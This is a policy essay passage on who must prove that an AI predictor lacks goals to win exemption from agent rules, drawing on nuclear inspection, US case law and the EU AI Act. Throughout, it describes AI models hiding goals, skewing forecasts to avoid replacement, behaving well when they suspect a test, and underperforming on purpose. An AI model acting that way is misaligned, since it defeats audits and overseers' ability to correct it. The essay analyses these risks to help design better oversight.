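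Inspectors in Iraq had got further on nuclear weapons before the war. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that Iraq began cooperating extensively in 2003 and that the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme. One lesson Kelley draws, having taken part in inspections in Iraq and South Africa, is that other governments may refuse to accept that disarmament has succeeded. The party with the burden of proof therefore needs to know beforehand what evidence the decision-maker will accept.

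South Africa, by contrast, let inspectors into every place they asked to see, including a military site in the Kalahari Desert, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The country had secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them before signing a safeguards agreement in September 1991. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but the country handed over some from the mid-1970s, along with data on its first enrichment plant's electricity use since 1980. The uranium accounts for both enrichment plants contained discrepancies, which inspectors thought might come from poor measurement. They found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of sites and material was incomplete.

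They also reported no sign of a weapons programme. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, South Africa didn't disclose the programme until March 1993, six months later. The finding may still have been right, because it covered what South Africa had in 1991, when the bombs no longer existed. But a reader who took it to mean that South Africa had never built a bomb would have been wrong.

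After the disclosure, inspectors rechecked the production history. They also faced a gap like Iraq's, because South Africa had destroyed most of its weapons records. But the bombs needed highly enriched uranium, and the plant's operating history limited how much South Africa could have made. By September 1993 the inspectors had found that this amount was consistent with what South Africa had declared, once they included the uranium from the weapons. This made it unlikely that South Africa had kept a bomb, even without a complete record of the dismantling. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002 and first received the broader conclusion for 2010, nineteen years after signing its safeguards agreement.

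### How far the methods apply to a trained network

The forecasting firm could state its claim as a vet would, for example by saying with 95 per cent confidence that its model skews fewer than one in 1,000 of its forecasts about companies that might replace it. If auditors caught a quarter of the skewed forecasts planted in test copies, they would need to check the answers to about 12,000 randomly chosen questions and find no skewed forecasts. A test of that size is feasible, and anyone could check the arithmetic.

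The result would be less reassuring than a clean cattle survey, though, because an infection spreads between animals, while a goal that affects one forecast needn't affect any others. The model might skew only the forecast that determines whether the firm keeps it, and any feasible random sample would probably miss that question. Testing more copies of the model doesn't help either, because they are identical, and testing 332 of them is like testing one cow 332 times. Auditors would do better to follow the Swiss example and concentrate on the questions most likely to reveal a hidden goal.

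The firm might prefer to rely on its record. WOAH allows a country to claim freedom from a disease without a special survey if the disease hasn't occurred there for at least 25 years. The disease must also cause recognisable signs, and for at least the last ten years the country must have required people to report cases and had an early-warning system. The forecasting model would fail the condition about recognisable signs, because a skewed forecast can look just like an honest mistake.

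An AI audit is closer to a nuclear inspection than to a cattle survey because the subject may hide what the auditor is looking for. A state may hide its uranium from an inspector, and one of the saboteur models behaved well because it suspected a test. The IAEA relies partly on evidence that the state can't easily stage, such as satellite images and traces of uranium in dust. Auditors could similarly use training records and the network's internal activity as well as its answers. If they had seen only the answers, a regulator could follow the IAEA's practice and draw a narrower conclusion about the behaviour they tested.

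Another difference is that a country's disease status becomes less certain each year because an infection may arrive, while a network can't acquire a new goal unless its weights change. Further training can quickly give it one, so an audit of the old version may provide little evidence about the new one.

The method that worked best in South Africa was to work out how much enriched uranium the country could have made, which set an upper limit on how many bombs might exist. This method is also the hardest to apply to AI, because researchers know of no resource that a network must use up to acquire a goal, so auditors have nothing comparable to measure.

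## What does AI law require of those who claim an exemption?

No AI law now in force appears to exempt a system because it has no goals, so the forecasting firm's application is still hypothetical. But legislators have exempted some AI systems on other grounds, and American courts have a general rule about who must prove that an exemption applies when the statute doesn't specify.

### The general rule on exemptions

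In US law, whoever claims the benefit of an exception generally has to prove that it applies. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948). Morton Salt offered quantity discounts on table salt, and only five grocery chains had ever bought enough to get its lowest price. A federal statute restricted such discounts unless they reflected real savings in cost, and the Court held that the company had to prove the savings.

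In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), a maker of animal feed had sold nearly $2 million of its shares to employees without registering the offer. The company claimed the exemption for sales that involve no public offering, saying that it had offered shares only to "key employees". The buyers included a stenographer, an electrician and the foreman of a bake shop. The Court asked whether these people needed the information that registration would have given them, regardless of what the company called them. It put the burden of proof on the company, which hadn't shown that they could get the information any other way. A court could treat the word "non-agentic" similarly and ask whether the people affected by the forecasting model need the protection of the agent rules, whatever the firm calls its product.

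The January 2025 overtime case fits this pattern. Proskauer's *SCOTUS* explains that workers must prove the elements of their claim and the employer must prove the exemption. The forecasting firm would probably face the standard of proof that the U.S. Supreme Court applied there, a preponderance of the evidence, unless legislators chose a higher one.

Three months later, *Cunningham v. Cornell University* settled who has to raise an exemption. Cornell employees claimed that their pension plans had overpaid for record-keeping. The pension statute bans certain dealings between a plan and the companies that serve it, and a separate section exempts reasonable arrangements for necessary services. According to Groom Law Group's *Cunningham v. Cornell*, the Court held unanimously that the university had to plead and prove the exemption, and that the employees didn't have to allege that none applied.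 By the same reasoning, if a statute covered capable AI systems generally and exempted non-agentic ones in another section, someone who sued the forecasting firm for ignoring the agent rules wouldn't need to mention goals at all.

Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* describes a concurring opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the ruling but disliked its consequences. He warned that lawsuits over common and innocent conduct would now reach discovery, the expensive stage at which each side must hand over documents. An honest developer of predictors could face the same expense before anyone had produced evidence that its system has a goal. But discovery would also give critics training records they otherwise lack. Alito suggested that judges order plaintiffs to respond early to a claimed exemption, which in an AI case would at least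 make critics explain why they doubt the firm's claim.

Who bears the burden of proof can depend on whether legislators put an exclusion in a separate provision or in a definition. Supreme Court Decision Syllabus, a podcast that summarises the Court's opinions, notes that *Cunningham* relied on an earlier case about exemptions set out in separate provisions. An exclusion written into a definition is different, because whoever enforces a law normally has to show that the law covers the defendant. Warner's bill includes a goal in its definition of an agent, so the enforcer would presumably have to prove that the forecasting model pursues one.

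Colorado's AI Act used both techniques when legislators passed it in 2024. It expressly required anyone relying on one of its listed exemptions to demonstrate that they qualified. But it excluded systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" in its definition of a high-risk system, not in that list, so the clause about the burden apparently didn't apply to them. (Legislators later postponed the Act.)

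### The European Union's self-declared exemption

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, covers predictors as well as agents. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in full in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), includes systems that infer "for explicit or implicit objectives" how to generate outputs such as predictions. The forecasting firm would probably fail if it argued that a model without goals has no objectives and so isn't an AI system. The Commission's earlier guidelines on the definition give optimising a cost function as an example of an explicit objective, and developers train predictors to do that.

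The heaviest duties in the Act apply to *high-risk* systems. Some are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because Annex III lists their intended use, such as hiring, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness or controlling borders. Forecasting bank failures doesn't seem to be on the list. But suppose the firm also offers its model to lenders, to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay. That use is on the list, so the firm now has to comply with the high-risk rules or qualify for an exemption.

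Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a listed system from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 6*). The exemption applies where the system meets any one of four conditions. The table lists these conditions with examples from the Commission's draft guidelines, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describe them.

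| What the system is intended to do | May qualify | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate documents | Scoring documents by how useful they are to an assessment |
| Improve the result of work that a person has completed | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Producing a materially different result |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Checking whether hiring decisions depart from earlier ones | The same check, if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
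| Prepare for an assessment | Indexing, searching or linking files | Recommending how to decide a particular case |

None of the conditions mentions goals or autonomy. The guidelines list interview-scheduling software among the systems that can qualify for the exemption, and such software could well be an agent that reads calendars, writes to candidates and rebooks cancelled interviews. A system that predicts how well each candidate would do the job wouldn't qualify, even if everyone agreed that it had no goals, because its output could determine who gets hired.

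Systems that predict human behaviour face a further obstacle, because a system that carries out *profiling* is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even when it meets one of the conditions for exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their work performance, economic situation or reliability. The firm's loan forecasts fit this definition closely. The EU is concerned here with how a prediction can affect the person it is about, which has little to do with whether the model has goals.

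### Who has to prove what under Article 6

A provider (the Act's word for the company responsible for a system) decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Under Article 6(4), it must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and give the document to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. Under the draft guidelines, according to Data Protection Report, the document should explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for the exemption it meets and why, and why it doesn't perform profiling.

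The provider doesn't have to wait for a reply. If no authority ever reviews the file, the product stays on the market without the high-risk duties. American food makers can similarly declare their own ingredients safe, with the important difference that a European provider must register.

The European Commission's *Article 80* requires an authority to have "sufficient reason" to think that a system is high-risk before evaluating it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply within a set period. The provider faces a fine if it misses that deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrected it in time would apparently not be fined.

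The provider bears a burden of production, though it may never have to show its evidence to anyone. Neither article specifies who loses if the evaluation is inconclusive. Since the provider's classification stands until an authority finds otherwise, the authority seems to bear the burden of persuasion in practice. The Act doesn't set a standard of proof for this question either.

That arrangement is more workable than it would be for a non-agentic exemption, because the four conditions are mostly about what the product is for. An authority can read the instructions, look at the screens and see whether the software finds duplicates or scores applicants. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Data Protection Report, a provider that meets a condition need not separately show that its system poses no significant risk. This makes the provider's job easier, because an inspector can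 usually check whether a system meets a condition more easily than whether it poses a significant risk.

Nobody knows yet how well this will work. The rules for Annex III systems, including the exemption, don't apply until 2 December 2027.

### Registration and the draft guidelines of 2026

The postponement came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for systems that use the exemption. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the EU's data protection authorities objected, and the Council and Parliament kept a simplified version of the duty. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

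The simplification still removed something useful. The Omnibus deleted two items from the information that providers must register. One was a short summary of the grounds for the claim, according to the earlier text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Providers must still state which condition they rely on, so a critic could learn from the database that the forecasting firm says its model does only preparatory work, but not why the firm thinks so. The full reasoning stays in a file that only the authorities can demand.

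The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the exemption by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have adopted it by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably follow them.

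Under the draft, the exemption is narrow. The four conditions are exhaustive, so a provider can't qualify by arguing more generally that its system is harmless. In an example from Data Protection Report, software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt, but software that works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job is not.

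The firm might also point out that its loan forecasts only appear on a screen and that a bank employee makes every decision. Under the draft, this doesn't change the classification either, because the system's intended purpose is the same whether or not somebody checks its output. The firm could use it only as evidence that the model plays a minor part in the decision. The draft is stricter than an approach that exempts products because they can do little by themselves. For loan decisions this seems right, since employees often go along with a number from a computer.

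The Commission also wants authorities to assess combined systems as a whole. Enzai, a company that sells compliance software, quotes the draft as extending this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". Suppose the forecasting firm sells lenders a model that estimates the risk of default, a second program that turns the estimate into a grade, and a third that writes to the applicant. The letter-writing program might qualify as procedural if sold alone, but under the draft it loses the exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the lending decision. Freshfields notes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work, and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

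This rule applies only if the components together serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that repairs code or moves a company's money between accounts may be outside Annex III, however much freedom it has. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the kinds of system that an assessment body is qualified to examine, but this doesn't add requirements for agents or relax them for predictors.

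Testing a claim about goals would also require an agreed method, and European standards bodies have struggled to produce standards even on more familiar subjects. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 had published only one, on quality management. A provider that conforms to such a standard is presumed to have complied with the matching duties.

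### The presumption of systemic risk

The EU rules closest to the critic's worries are those on general-purpose models, and they clearly place the burden on the developer. Developers of models with *systemic risk* must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

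A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training calculations as six times the number of weights times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. In its first experiments, LawZero planned to train predictors with up to about 10 billion weights from scratch. A predictor of that size would cross the threshold only after training on some 170 trillion fragments, so it would very probably stay below it. A full-scale predictor costing billions of dollars would almost certainly exceed it.

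The European Commission's *Article 52* describes how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak and the developer hasn't demonstrated that the model presents no such risks, the model counts as having systemic risk.

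An American federal court would normally require a party facing a presumption only to produce some evidence against it. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires more, because the provider loses if the Commission remains unconvinced. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) cites the Commission's guidelines to confirm that the provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. The provider must also keep meeting its duties while the matter is in doubt, so it can't gain by leaving the evidence unclear.

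According to Orrick, a developer may have to notify the Commission before it has finished training, which makes its task harder. No auditor can test the final model at that stage, so the developer can argue only from the model's design, its data and what the developer plans to reward. LawZero's theorem is at least an argument of that kind, but a firm that relied on clean audits would have nothing to submit yet.

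On Orrick's account of the guidelines, a developer has to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. Showing that the model has no goals would not be enough, since a goal-free predictor that could answer any question in virology would still have those capabilities. The wording of Article 52 seems broad enough to let a developer raise the point, because an absence of goals would be a specific characteristic of the model. But the developer would have to argue that such capabilities aren't dangerous without goals, and an obvious reply is that people could misuse accurate answers.

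Agency is one factor when the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as its size and number of users. A predictor with no tools would have a better chance of avoiding designation than an agent of the same size, but it would not be exempt, because the Commission also weighs the other criteria.

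A predictor might also be exempt because of the form of its answers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list two signs that a model is general-purpose: training on more than 10^23 calculations and an ability to generate language, images or video. The forecasting model returns only a probability, so the firm could argue that the model generates none of these, although a model that can put a probability on any statement in plain language is surely general in the ordinary sense. The argument depends on the output format, so if it worked, it would also exempt an agentic model with the same format.

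### American bills and state laws

California's SB 1047 came closest of any American bill to exempting AI systems proven to lack a given property. Early drafts from 2024 exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as significantly helping someone to make a chemical weapon. The drafts first called this a positive safety determination and later a limited duty exemption. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that others might make to the model after training, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

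The drafts therefore gave the developer the burden of proof and set a demanding, if vague, standard. They also protected developers who made a mistake in good faith and reported it promptly. Opponents objected that a developer could hardly know what a model could do before training it. The bill no longer included the exemption when the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them.

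The exemption concerned capabilities, which testers can check by, for example, asking a model to plan a synthesis and seeing how far it gets. The model may underperform on purpose, but testers at least know what success looks like. A developer who had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hidden goal would have to meet a similar standard with much weaker tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, dropped the idea of an exemption. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations, so it would cover a large predictor like any other model. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses agency through the harms that developers must consider and report. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, or that without meaningful human oversight does something that would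 be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses computing power and revenue to determine whom it covers.

Under such laws, a developer that believes its model has no goals can say so in its published safety documents, and nobody has to decide whether the claim is true. The claim may reduce the work of planning for loss of control, but the developer must still plan for it.

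The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses agency in its definition of artificial superintelligence. It defines the term partly as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, and includes systems that could easily be modified to do so. That could cover a predictor that is easy to put inside a scaffold. But the bill's duty to submit to government testing depends on computing power, so a developer would gain no exemption by proving that its system could never become an agent.

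Anthropic took a different view of the burden in a bill it circulated in Congress in 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be nearly impossible today for a risk that comes from hidden goals. Even a positive result from the stronger audit in the earlier example makes a goal only 87 per cent likely, and it doesn't show whether the goal would lead to catastrophe, let alone soon. The government would have to wait for an incident or rely on dangers that are easier to demonstrate, such as help with weapons. A demanding standard of proof is easier to defend for blocking a model completely than for refusing an exemption, because a mistaken block harms the developer far more.

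### Proposals to regulate by agency

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed special legal rules for *long-term planning agents*, which are systems designed to produce plans and to prefer those that better serve a goal over a long period. The main concern in the article is that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind could recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over. Tests would then be uninformative, or dangerous if they gave the agent a real opportunity to cause harm.

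Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't let developers build such agents if the agents may be dangerously capable. Regulators would estimate the resources needed to produce one, and require developers to report when they have those resources and how they use them. In effect, developers couldn't rebut the presumption against these agents by testing, because no test result would win permission.

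The category depends largely on what developers design and train a system to do. This is much easier to apply than a rule about what the weights contain, because a regulator can check the training records to see whether a model was rewarded for the results of long plans. The forecasting firm would be outside the rules if its records showed no such training. But the critic suspects that the model acquired a goal without anyone designing it to plan, and a rule based on design would miss such a goal. The proposal also covers far more systems than it might have seemed to in 2024, because the leading companies now train their models on long tasks and sell them as agents.

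Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes agency one part of a broader test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would keep duties light for systems that are strong in only one of these. As a system becomes strong in more of them, its developer would face stricter licensing, have to make a safety case, and become strictly liable for harm (liable even without being careless). Developers could use safe harbours from that liability for systems that clearly lack one of the three properties. Aguirre would forbid, for now, the development of any system above a fixed amount of computing power.

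Under this scheme, a successful non-agentic claim would reduce the duties that apply to a highly capable predictor but not end them, because the predictor would still be strong in generality and intelligence. Claimants would also gain less from a false claim. Autonomy is easier to observe than goals, since it depends partly on a product's tools and permissions. But someone would have to decide how much autonomy is "high", and the scheme would have to treat a predictor and the same predictor inside a scaffold as different systems.

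### Relabelling and splitting

An exemption for non-agentic systems would give companies a reason to change what they call their products. A company might advertise an "agent" because the word helps sell software, while telling the regulator that it makes a decision-support tool. The European Commission addresses this problem for high-risk uses in its draft guidelines. It writes that excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote it, and that any limits must be clear and consistent across all its materials. Paul, Weiss adds that for safety components of regulated products, a label like "performance optimiser" won't help if a realistic failure could physically hurt someone.

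These rules work because they rely on comparing one public statement with another, or with what the product visibly does. They can expose a company that calls an agent a predictor, but they can't show whether a system that is marketed as a predictor and appears to behave like one has a goal in its weights.

Penalties deter false claims only if authorities find them often enough. Suppose complying with the high-risk rules costs a company *C*, an authority reviews a fraction *q* of the claims, and it can prove deliberate evasion in a fraction *r* of the false ones it reviews, for which it imposes a fine *F*. A company that falsely claims the exemption expects to pay *q*(*C* + *rF*), since after a review it must comply anyway. Claiming is cheaper than complying as long as

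*q*(*C* + *rF*) < *C*

To take invented but not outlandish figures, if complying costs €400,000 and authorities review one claim in ten and prove evasion a quarter of the time, the fine has to exceed €14.4 million for honesty to be cheaper. The AI Act's maximum for most breaches by companies is barely enough, at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the maximum is whichever is lower, and the European Union extended that concession to somewhat larger companies in the Omnibus. A firm with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000, which wouldn't deter it because complying would cost more.

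Proving deliberate evasion would be even harder if the exemption depended on goals. A company that scores job applicants but claims only to sort them knows that it is lying. The forecasting firm, however, may sincerely believe that its model has no goals, and an authority that can't establish whether the model has goals can hardly prove that the firm knew it did. *r* would then be close to zero, and the firm would risk little more than having to comply later.

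A subtler tactic is to split a product into exempt parts. A developer could sell a predictor that only returns probabilities, while a partner sells a scaffold that contains no AI and only follows instructions. Both could truthfully claim that their part is non-agentic, and the customer would assemble an agent from the two. The European draft's rule on combined systems would cover this if the combination had a high-risk purpose. Similarly, a developer can train a small model to copy a large one and then cite only the modest computing power used to train the small one. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission also counts the computing power that went into the original. The same principle would suit predictors made by fine-tuning an agentic model, because their earlier training matters more than the final stage.

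Treating the combination as one system does not settle who is responsible for it. Under the AI Act, a company that buys a system and gives it a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Data Protection Report warns that this can happen by accident, for example when an employer uses a general-purpose tool to build an agent that screens CVs. The company that assembled the agent would then have to document the whole system, even though the predictor's developer holds the training records and the scaffold's seller wrote the code. Paul, Weiss reported in July that the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on how to divide responsibility among these companies.

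## How could the burden be divided between the parties?

A legislature can divide the burden of proof between the parties. American courts do this in discrimination cases, where the employer knows why it rejected an applicant and the applicant can often only guess. They follow three steps from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

Percy Green, a black civil rights activist, had taken part in illegal protests against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas after it laid him off. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it turned him down because of the protests. Under the Court's first step, the applicant must show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications. Next, the employer must give a legitimate reason for the rejection. Finally,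 the applicant can try to show that this reason is a pretext, for example by showing that the company kept or hired white workers who had done similar things. Green had the chance to do so but lost his case.

The first step is easy, but it rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy. The second commits the employer to a specific reason, which the applicant can then challenge. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court explained that only the burden of production moves to the employer. The burden of persuasion stays with the applicant throughout, so the employer wins if the judge can't decide whether its reason was genuine.

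The philosopher Douglas Walton described ordinary arguments in a similar way. The parties settle at the start who has to prove what, and after that only the tactical burden (the need to answer the latest argument) moves between them. The other side must accept a reasonable argument or question it, and Walton drew up standard questions for each common type of argument. If somebody relies on an expert, for example, the other side can ask whether the expert works in the right field or is biased. In 2007 Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Walton built a formal model in which such questions have different effects. Asking about the expert's field is enough to require an answer, but anyone who suggests bias must give some evidence of it.

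The same distinction applies to a critic's doubts about an AI system. A critic can ask which version of the model was tested without offering any evidence, and the developer must answer. A claim that the model recognised the test and hid its goal is more like an accusation of bias, and the critic should have to support it, perhaps with a passage in which the model's reasoning mentions a test.

### A predictor for drug research

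Suppose a developer sells universities a predictor that estimates how likely a candidate drug is to damage the liver. Researchers use the estimates to decide which compounds to test further. The developer wants an exemption from the rules on agents, and a patients' group opposes it.

The developer goes first, and has to make a claim that someone could refute. "Our model has no goals" is too vague. A better claim is that the model's estimate changes by more than two percentage points on fewer than one question in 1,000 when it is told the consequences of its answer. The developer lists those consequences, such as whether a trial goes ahead, whether the university renews its licence and whether the developer replaces the model. None of these affects whether a compound damages the liver, so they shouldn't change the model's estimate.

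With the claim, the developer files:

- a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, the scaffold's code, and a list of the product's tools and permissions
- the training records, including what training rewarded and whether the model began as a chat model
- the audit results, with evidence of how often the audit catches planted shifts.

For that last item, auditors might examine 20 copies with a planted shift and 20 without. If they catch 15 of the planted shifts and raise one false alarm, the audit looks like the stronger one in the earlier examples. But 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the filing should give that range. If the developer leaves out any of these items, the application does not proceed.

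The patients' group then gets access to the model and records, since a critic without access would rarely find any flaws. The group has a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to file its doubts. For each doubt, it must identify the part of the claim or evidence it disputes, give a reason, and state what result would settle the doubt.

Suppose the group writes 20 pairs of questions about real compounds. The two questions in a pair are identical except that one adds that a high estimate would lead the university to cancel its licence. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the extra sentence lowers the estimate. All the changes are smaller than two points, so they don't refute the claim. But if random errors were equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, they would lower it in at least 18 of 20 pairs only about once in 5,000 tries. The developer should have to answer the doubt this raises.

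The group should also have to disclose how many patterns it looked for. If it tested for 100 unrelated patterns, it had about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one this striking by luck.

The developer replies that any mention of cancellation slightly lowers the model's estimates, whatever is at stake. It can test this by writing 200 new pairs in which a *low* estimate would lead to the loss of the licence. The estimates should now rise if the model is protecting its position, and fall again if the wording is responsible. Like Green's evidence about white workers, the test distinguishes the stated reason from the suspected one. The developer can also concede a doubt and narrow its claim, or retrain the model and start again.

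| The group's doubt | What the developer must do | If the doubt stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors nearly all favour keeping the licence | Run the reversed test | Raises the estimated probability of a goal, perhaps enough for refusal |
| Two weeks of training records are missing | Find them, or show from saved copies that nothing important changed | The panel assumes a less favourable training method |
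| The audit never covered children's medicines | Plant shifts there and repeat the audit | The exemption excludes children's medicines |
| A clever enough model would hide its goal | Nothing, until the group proposes a test | No effect |

An independent panel decides which doubts the developer has answered, and then whether to grant the exemption. The burden of persuasion stays with the developer, who is asking for the exemption, just as it stays with the plaintiff in a discrimination case. The legislature should say so in advance and set the highest probability of a hidden goal at which the panel may grant an exemption. It should base that threshold on how much harm would come from exempting a system that has a hidden goal and from refusing one that doesn't. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent, and after the audit the panel puts the probability of a hidden goal at 10 per cent. If the pattern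 in the model's errors is three times as likely in a model with a goal as in one without, and the developer can't explain it, the probability rises to 25 per cent and the panel refuses the exemption.

Critics could abuse this procedure by filing hundreds of doubts to delay a decision. The time limit helps, and so does letting the panel reject any doubt that comes without a proposed test. Delay also costs the developer less than it would cost a drug company awaiting approval, because the developer can sell the predictor under the agent rules in the meantime.

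### Defeaters and what reopens a decision

Engineers who write safety cases call a specific doubt a *defeater*. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, who developed a method for handling defeaters at Carnegie Mellon University, used the example of a claim that pressing a switch will turn on a light. The bulb may be dead, the power may be off, or the switch may not be connected. Confidence in the claim grows as checks rule out these possibilities.

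Their method distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. The pattern in the predictor's errors attacks the claim itself, and the missing records attack the evidence. The gap over children's medicines attacks the step from the evidence to the claim, because even an accurate audit might not support a claim about every medicine. The developer needs a different kind of answer in each case. For instance, more audits of the usual kind would not resolve the problem of the missing records.

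Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as three out of five. The fraction is a useful record of progress but not a probability, and a developer could raise it by listing doubts that are easy to eliminate, which is one reason to have critics add to the list. In the later Assurance 2.0 approach, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby keep defeaters in the safety case even after someone has answered them, so that later reviewers can see what earlier ones considered and why they were satisfied. Small doubts can remain if somebody records them and explains why they are acceptable. The Nimrod's safety case also recorded open hazards, but leaving them open had no consequences.

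The panel can also use the record to see what a later change affects. If the developer retrains the predictor, even briefly, every answer that depended on the old weights is in doubt again. If a university instead connects the predictor to software that orders compounds and runs laboratory robots, the answers about the network still hold because the weights are the same. But the original claim was about a product that only displays numbers, so the exemption lapses for that university until someone has justified a claim about the new product. Adding a tool, such as email, should have the same effect.

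The exemption should also expire after a fixed time, perhaps two years. Although unchanged weights can't acquire a new goal, auditors get better at finding existing ones, and by then researchers may be asking questions that the original tests didn't cover.

A critic who raises a new and specific doubt could reopen the case at any time. The exemption should probably stay in force while the panel considers the doubt, since otherwise critics could suspend an exemption just by filing. If a change by the developer reopens the case, the exemption should stop until the panel decides, because the developer chose when to make the change.

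### Liability, insurance and penalties

A legislature could instead exempt any developer that asks and make it pay for any harm its system causes. The developer, which knows its product best, would then decide how much testing is worthwhile. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that this works badly when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it or often escape being sued.

Both problems arise with the drug predictor. Suppose a hidden goal has a 10 per cent chance of causing €500 million of harm, and a €5 million audit would prevent most of it. The expected harm is €50 million, so the audit is well worth its cost. But a developer with only €20 million of assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is €2 million and it has no financial reason to buy the audit.

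Lawsuits would also address only some of the harm. If the predictor labels a toxic compound safe and trial volunteers fall ill, they can sue, although the developer will point out that animal tests missed the danger too. But if it labels a useful drug toxic, researchers drop the drug and nobody learns which patients it would have cured. A predictor that skewed its results to keep its licence could make useful drugs look toxic for years without anyone suing.

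Compulsory insurance would deal with the developer's lack of money. An insurer covering the full €500 million would have to charge a premium of at least €50 million unless the developer convinced it that the risk was lower. The developer would still bear a burden of persuasion, but the insurer rather than a public panel would judge the evidence. The insurer would have the same imperfect audits and no record of past losses on which to base the premium. American nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the largest possible accidents. In 1957 Congress required operators to buy as much cover as they could get and limited their total liability, which left some of the risk with the public.

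Penalties for false claims are more useful if they apply to facts the developer certainly knows. It is close to impossible to prove that a developer lied about its system's goals, but an authority can prove that it hid two weeks of training records or denied having started from a chat model. Employees know these facts too. Under the American False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, a whistleblower can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. A similar reward would make it risky for a developer to falsify its filing.

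Liability and insurance work better as conditions of an exemption than as replacements for proof. They give the developer a reason to look for problems that the panel missed, but they don't help a university find out whether the predictor it uses has a goal.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have tried a voluntary version of this exchange. Anthropic claims that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR examines the argument. They aren't disputing whether the models have goals, since the models are openly agents.

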